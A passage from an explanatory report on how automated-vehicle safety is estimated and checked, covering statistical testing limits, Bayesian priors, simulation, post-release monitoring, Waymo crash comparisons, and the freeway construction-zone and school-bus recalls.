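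Injuries are much more common than deaths, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the rule of three requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Road testing can therefore support a claim about injuries in general after far fewer miles than a claim about deaths. Waymo alone has since driven more than 220 million miles, although with many versions of its software.

Aviation engineers met this problem decades earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear with one test unit, and 114 years with 10,000. They call software ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours, which is also the limit for the parked vans.

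Developers normally fix bugs as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also examined models that predict reliability from how the failure rate changes with each fix. In one experimental program, the rate fell with each of the first six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the argument in Bayesian terms. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a given time without failing can expect only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. A million hours without a failure is therefore weak support for a claim about the next billion hours.

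### What engineers know before the test

Engineers usually have some opinion of a car's safety before they test it on the road. Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to take earlier evidence into account. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could justify. In the conservative version, they only have to state how confident they were before the road test that the car met an ambitious goal.

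Let ε be the goal, θ the prior confidence that the car meets it, and p the less strict limit that the team wants to prove. Many distributions of the failure rate fit this judgement, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence after the test. If no failures occur, that distribution assumes that the car either only just meets the goal or only just exceeds the limit. The confidence after n encounters is then

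θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the parked vans, suppose the goal is one failure in 10 million encounters, 100 times better than the limit. To reach 95% confidence in the limit, the team needs these results:

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths. A team that was 90% confident its cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers. A team that was 10% confident would need 476 million.

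The reduction in testing is justified only if the engineers' 90% confidence is justified. A car that fails once in 100,000 encounters would pass the 75,000-encounter test 47% of the time, so the test would often fail to reveal that the engineers were overconfident. Under this method, no amount of testing can support a limit stricter than the goal.

One failure also increases the testing needed by more than it does under the rule of three. Suppose nobody would believe a failure probability below one in a billion. In the worst case, a car that met the goal would have that failure probability, so a failure would be strong evidence that the car missed the goal. The team with 90% prior confidence would then need about 996,000 encounters, 13 times as many as before.

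Prior confidence could come from simulations, or from a backup simple enough to verify by conventional methods. Such a backup may help less with missed pedestrians, because it cannot stop for someone its sensors don't detect. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends the method, also finds that prior knowledge can help substantially if the design justifies strong expectations of safety. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the reliability people want from automated cars.

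### Testing the detector on labelled images

Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for building a car first and then trying to prove its safety only by driving it. If the sensors fail independently, testing them separately avoids much of this driving.

Testing a single detector directly can still require a very large number of images. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many it would take to show that a perception system causes few enough deaths in Germany. They started from one death per 250 million km and assumed that one image every 10 m is enough, which gives 25 billion images. The rule of three raises this to 75 billion. Requiring the car to be ten times safer than a human driver, and allowing perception to account for half of the remaining risk, brings the total to 1.5 trillion.

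Labelling would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output, at five minutes per image and the German minimum wage of the time. This is their lowest estimate, though several of its factors are rough assumptions. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the amount of data needed about a hundredfold.

Labelling errors also matter more when the permitted failure rate is this low. Suppose a team records 300,000 encounters and its labellers overlook the pedestrian in one out of 1,000. If the detector misses the pedestrian in a tenth of those 300 encounters and in no others, it has failed 30 times, or once in every 10,000 encounters. The team would record no failures and claim a rate below one in 100,000.

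False alarms are harder to label than misses. Analysts can see afterwards whether a car that drove on should have braked, but if a car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and that the answer depends on the model they use.

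Their main result is that logs of software failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims if they don't record whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm. This can happen even if the assessor tries to interpret the logs cautiously. Their calculations assume that the labels are correct, so wrong labels would add to the uncertainty.

### Choosing difficult scenarios

Most encounters in ordinary driving are easy and reveal little. A team can instead stage difficult ones, measure how often the car fails in each kind, and weight the results by how common each kind is on the road:

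overall failure rate = Σ (share of encounters of each kind) × (failure rate for that kind)

For example, suppose 1% of pedestrians step out when low sun is shining into the camera. The overall limit is 10 failures per million encounters, and the team allows low sun to account for 8 of them. The car may then fail in 0.000008 / 0.01 = 0.08% of low-sun encounters. To show that it meets this limit, the team needs 3,750 staged encounters without a failure. Staging them with a dummy on a test track, at 100 a day, would take less than six weeks. Waiting for the same number on public roads would take 37.5 million hours.

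The other 99% of encounters can account for only the remaining 2 failures per million. Showing this by the rule of three would take almost 1.5 million encounters without a failure, five times as many as the original test. Staging difficult scenarios therefore reduces the total testing needed only if the team has another reason to believe that failures are very rare in the easy ones.

Like recall, the result depends on how common each condition is. If low sun occurs in 3% of encounters instead of 1%, the same car fails in up to 26 of every million, well over the limit.

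Simulations use a similar technique called importance sampling. Suppose low sun is present in 1% of real encounters but in half of 100,000 simulated ones. Each low-sun failure then counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. If the car fails 40 times in low sun and never otherwise, the estimated rate is 40 × 0.02 / 100,000, or 8 per million. With realistic frequencies, the same number of simulated encounters would produce about one failure, too few for a useful estimate. But a single failure in ordinary light would count as 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 failures and raise the estimate from 8 to 28 per million.

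Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compared scenario-based testing with ordinary driving and found that neither is always better. They argue that scenario-based testing needs a firmer statistical basis before it can support safety claims.

### How BMW simulates crashes

Werling and colleagues combine staged tests, fleet data and simulation. They demonstrate the method on the stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, a situation the car meets once every 50 hours. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

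Their process starts with the factor tests described earlier, which engineers run on a test track to find what noticeably affects each sensor's detection distance. They then draw a causal network to show which factors, such as rain, influence several things at once.

The next step is to fit a statistical model to each part of the network. Data from customers' cars show how often each combination of speed, angle and position occurs, and that 72% of the blocking vehicles are cars and 28% are trucks. Accident data give the chance of injury for a given change of speed. For the sensors, the team re-enacts the scenario 1,000 times on the track, choosing the conditions to match the fleet data. The three sensors have the same 0, 1 and 2 misses as in the pedestrian example. (At this point the paper's estimates of their failure probabilities are ten times too low.)

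In the remaining runs, the measured conditions explain about half of the variation in the logarithm of one sensor's detection distance, and the model treats the rest as random.

A computer then draws 100,000 artificial encounters from these models. In each one, the car starts its response at the middle of the three sensors' trigger distances, since two of the three have to agree. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h and the sensors trigger at 25, 20 and 9 m. The car responds at 20 m and covers 5 m before the brakes act, which leaves 15 m. It decelerates at 7 m/s², so the collision speed is

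√(v² − 2 × 7 × 15) = √(16.7² − 210) = 8.2 m/s, or about 30 km/h

The program converts each collision speed into a probability of injury and averages the results. The average probability of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 in 100,000 encounters. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 injuries per million hours, roughly ten times the budget for all scenarios together.

In a sensitivity analysis, the team plotted the injury risk against each input and found that the car's speed mattered most, while more accurate brake control would hardly help. Shortening the delay before the sensors confirm an obstacle would have caused more needless braking, and lowering the whole system's top speed would have made it much less useful. In the fleet data, vehicles stuck out into the lane because traffic in the next lane was congested, so the team instead limited how much faster the car may drive than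 the traffic beside it. They set the limit low enough to bring the risk back within the budget.

This process gives much more detail than counting failures, and it let the team find a dangerous design before customers drove it. But the margin of error on the simulated risk, about 19% either way, covers only the randomness of the simulation, not mistakes in the models.

Rare, very late detections are a particular concern. The fitted model predicts a detection distance at least four standard deviations below average about once in 32,000 encounters. The team's 1,000 measured runs can confirm that the model fits typical detections, but not that it predicts these extremes accurately. If such late detections were ten times as common as predicted, the track tests would probably not reveal it.

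Werling and colleagues partly guard against other mistakes. They test on data that the developers have not used, and recommend restricting the developers' access to it. They also compare some simulated encounters with the actual vehicle's behaviour.

### Checking a simulator against the road

A simulation can be wrong about the traffic, the sensors or both. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test that estimates an automated vehicle's crash rate in simulated traffic, where human drivers make mistakes with set probabilities. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the simulation produces 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of crash data from Michigan. The mix of crash types also resembles that in Ann Arbor.

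This match is surprisingly close for such rare events, but the tuning probably explains some of it. The developers adjusted how often the simulated drivers make each kind of mistake until the crash types matched real statistics, assuming that twice as many mistakes cause twice as many crashes. A stricter test would be to predict the crash rate in a city whose data they had not used. They also had no real measurements to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at traffic lights.

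Even if a simulation produces the right number of crashes, its road users may move unrealistically just before impact. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in existing simulations of dangerous traffic, including in how people behave, how vehicles move and how often different situations occur. Its simulator, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

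A simulation can have realistic traffic but unrealistic sensors. Many simulations give the planner the true positions of all objects, which leaves out perception errors. Others generate camera images, but if the simulated glare is milder than real glare, a detector may find a pedestrian that it might miss on the road. BMW's approach adds errors to the true positions instead of generating images, using the models fitted to track tests, so the simulated errors are only as realistic as those models.

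The rule of three also limits how well a team can check its simulator. If engineers re-enact 1,000 simulated encounters on a track and the real car does the same as the simulated one every time, the two could still disagree in 0.3% of encounters, which is 300 times the permitted failure rate. A billion simulated encounters would not reduce this uncertainty. The team could do better by comparing quantities that vary in every run, such as detection distance, to look for small differences between simulation and reality before they lead to a crash.

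### After a software update

Strictly, a test result applies only to the software that the team tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes this view and concludes that each version needs some testing on the road. Suppose 3,000 cars each drive 4,000 hours a year and the company updates the software every month. Each version drives a million hours and meets 10,000 pedestrians who step out. If it never fails, the company can claim a failure rate below one in 3,300, which is 30 times weaker than the limit, and would then have to start again with the next version.

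A record of steady improvement does not solve this. Zhao and colleagues applied eight models of improving reliability to 51 months of Waymo's tests in California, during which the human driver took over 528 times. After corrections for past errors, the models that agreed best gave a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. These estimates are useful for planning tests, but if the latest update had made the car much more dangerous, the models would not reflect that until the next failure.

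Some test evidence is still useful after a software update. BMW records the raw sensor data from its track tests and runs each new version of the software on the recordings, so engineers do not have to repeat the tests. This works well for detection, because the camera would record the same image of a pedestrian whichever version is running. It works less well once the car responds, because a car that brakes earlier under the new version would soon be in a different place from the recorded car. A new camera also makes the old recordings less useful, although they still show how often each situation occurs. If developers keep adjusting the software until it passes on the same recordings, it may do well on those and badly on others.

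Salako and Muhammad describe studies that extend conservative Bayesian inference to updates by carrying over evidence from the old version, on the assumption that the new one is an improvement. Suppose the team has 90% confidence that the updated car still fails no more than once in 100,000 encounters. By a rough calculation, the team then needs about 75,000 encounters without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the car fails no more than twice in 100,000, compared with 150,000 if it ignores the old version. The team still has to justify the 90%, which is difficult if it has retrained the detector and cannot tell which pedestrians the new version will miss.

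Another approach in their review, by Bishop and colleagues, is to release software in stages. A company could install an update on 100 cars first and add more only while the updated cars drive without failures, so that fewer people would be exposed to a bad update before anyone noticed. Each stage would last long enough to support a cautious prediction for the next one, but the company would not have to prove that the software meets the final limit before starting the release.

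## Checking the estimates once vehicles are on the road

The limit for the car passing the parked vans, one failure in 100,000 encounters, is based on the assumption that someone steps out once every 100 hours. An operator with a fleet in service can check this within days. If 1,000 cars each drive 4,000 hours a year, they should meet about 110 such pedestrians a day. If they meet 1,100 a day, the assumption was wrong by a factor of ten, and the permitted failure rate drops to one in a million encounters.

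Error rates are harder to check, because a car has no record of a pedestrian it never detected. More often, though, the car detects the pedestrian late or with only one of its sensors, and engineers can review the recordings to find what the other sensors missed.

Werling and colleagues give three reasons to keep monitoring a system after release. Engineers may have overlooked a hazardous scenario, real conditions may differ from the assumed ones, and the frequency of each scenario may change over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. For example, pedestrians who learn that robotaxis always stop may step out in front of them more often.

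### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, calls for companies to monitor safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the company has to treat the claim as doubtful, even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose the safety case for the car passing the vans claims that the camera detector misses at most one pedestrian in 4,000, the limit calculated earlier. The indicator could be the number of pedestrians each month whom the lidar detects stepping out and the camera does not. The fleet meets about 3,300 of these pedestrians a month, so a detector exactly at the limit would miss 0.8 of them on average. The company sets the alarm at four misses in a month:

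| True miss rate of the camera detector | Average misses a month | Chance of an alarm in any month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.8 | 1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1.7 | 9% |
| 1 in 400 | 8.3 | 97% |

If a software update made the detector ten times worse, the alarm would almost certainly go off within a month. It would take about a year on average if the detector became only twice as bad. A second alarm, set at 18 misses a year, would detect that smaller change about 70% of the time.

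This indicator can't reveal a pedestrian whom both sensors miss, for instance in fog. The company therefore also needs indicators that don't rely on comparing the sensors, such as complaints, police citations and collisions.

### BMW's monitoring

BMW monitors how often its Level 3 cars perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which the car stops itself, typically because the driver has not responded to a request to take over. Frequent stops are also a hazard on a motorway. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock to analyse every manoeuvre. If the manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly in one region or on one stretch of road, BMW must shut the system down there immediately under fixed criteria.

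Closing a stretch of road is a quick remedy because no one has to find the cause first. But a missed pedestrian would trigger neither the manoeuvre nor a takeover request. Werling and colleagues report that all the parameters BMW monitors are within the expected range, but they don't publish the figures or the alarm limits.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes far more. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

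| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
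| Injury, rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are rough calculations from the counts and treat the human rate as exact.

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo adds an estimate of unreported ones. It does not do this for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault and leaves out freeways. It also does not adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night.

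Waymo's researchers developed these methods, and Waymo runs the comparison. The methods have passed peer review at journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to support a conclusion about deaths. Its total of 271.3 million miles is just short of the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper article, also describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. With even one death in that distance, the 95% upper limit is about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used.

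### Independent analyses and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion from older data. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not really crashes, which left 736 crashes from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to the police. Of that 22%, 64 crashes involved driverless Waymo cars.

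Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

The study is not fully independent, because it relies on mileage that Waymo supplied, and Waymo's website lists an IIHS research officer among its research partners. But IIHS used its own method to select crashes and still found a large reduction.

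*Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the announcement, also reports that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is useful evidence about false alarms, because cars that often braked hard for no reason would probably be hit from behind more often than human drivers.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes con* (2026) reports that some critics argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with a fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. In a study of 25 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.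 But neither comparison isolates sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo says that nobody has good data on how far such people drive.

Koopman argues that overall safety figures can serve as public relations and draw attention away from rare situations, traffic jams and minor incidents. Infobae reports that Waymo's cars were in 797 crashes over six months under the federal definition, which includes any physical contact. That number is hard to interpret by itself because many of these contacts are trivial. Waymo estimates that in 41% of the crashes between vehicles or involving a single vehicle, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

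Crash counts can also rise while the cars become safer. The *Los Angeles Times* article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling.

Other robotaxi companies disclose too little for a comparable analysis. They have to report crashes to NHTSA, but not their mileage. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but could not calculate a rate for either because neither company had published its driverless mileage. Ten crashes would be a good record over 50 million miles but a poor one over one million. According to the Los Angeles Times, Zoox and Tesla both claim to be safer than human drivers, but outsiders can't check those claims without the mileage.

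IIHS does not think the current arrangement can keep up with a large expansion, even for Waymo, because researchers had to read and classify each crash report individually.

### Freeway construction zones

Between 11 April and 18 May 2026, Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times. Waymo told NHTSA that six of these entries were in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about planned closures, but on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

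Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, so they probably involved only a few closures. A confusing closure that misleads only some human drivers can cause errors in every car that runs the same software.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles with NHTSA on 17 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

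The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the later recall documents that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to the Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways, saying they pose an*, two incidents led to the ban. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco.

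California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It said the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective actions by Waymo. Waymo may return once it shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company stopped driverless freeway service in other states too.

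On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no permanent remedy yet, so Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers directing traffic, and The Straits Times reports that Waymo completed the update for it on 6 November.

Reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, cites an early report of 3,871, while Rivers gives 4,488. The figure for the June recall, which covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, was also 3,871. Rivers says the November recalls cover the sixth generation as well, so 4,488 is probably correct.

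None of the freeway incidents caused a collision or an injury, according to Waymo. The public figures are not enough to tell whether the June update helped. The filings list 13 events in 38 days before the update and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, but Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for the two periods. If its cars drove equally far on freeways in both, the rate per mile fell by about a fifth. If they drove three times as far in the autumn, it fell by almost three quarters. The two lists also may not count the same kinds of event. In any case, the update did not make the behaviour rare enough for the DMV.

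### School buses

In most of the US, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on too early. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributes this to a bad interaction between two features. An older one made the car move out of the way if it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the car predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way.

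Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more frequent. The company decided on 30 October to send out a correction, and the update reached the last car on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December after its cars passed stopped school buses. It knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. The Austin school district had counted 19 violations from all causes since the start of the school year. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), one car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo not to operate during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children.

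In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer says the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* puts the rate in Austin at about 1.5 violations a week, which is frequent enough for field data to test such a claim quickly. If the update had changed nothing, there would have been only a 5% chance of two school weeks without a violation.

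The school bus violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (an investigation into whether a recall remedy works) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

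Both statements could be true, because the later incidents may have happened before March or may not have led to citations. The agency's statement shows that the update did not eliminate the behaviour. It does not show that the update had no effect, because the defect existed for only about two months before the update and the period since then is much longer. The causes of the later incidents are still unknown and may differ from the original one.

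### How a low injury rate can hide a repeated fault

Waymo's cars can have few injury crashes and still repeat a dangerous mistake, because the mistake seldom injures anyone. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles in three months and illegally passes 100 stopped school buses. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would have about 34 injury crashes in that time. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child, the fault adds an average of 0.1 injury crashes, an increase of 0.3% that is too small to notice in the crash data. On average, the first child would be injured after two and a half years. An indicator that counts illegal passes would reveal the fault within days.

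Waymo's low injury rate is good evidence that its cars' total risk on ordinary city streets is well below that of average human drivers. The rate would be hard to explain if the company's hazard analysis had overlooked a common cause of injuries there. But it doesn't confirm the individual estimates in that analysis, since some may be too high and others too low. The comparison also excludes freeways, where the construction-zone incidents happened, so it provides no evidence about the risk on those roads.

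Waymo's cars repeatedly behaved wrongly at closed lanes and stopped buses, more often than the company was willing to accept, so either its estimates for these scenarios were too low or its tests did not represent them well. Incidents that continue after an update suggest that the tests of the update had the same weakness, or that the behaviour has another cause.

Neither hazard was obscure. Waymo had programmed its cars to stop for school buses, and they did so until a change to the prediction software affected an older rule about giving way. Its engineers therefore also have to check every other rule that depends on what the car expects another vehicle to do, because the same change could have affected those rules too.
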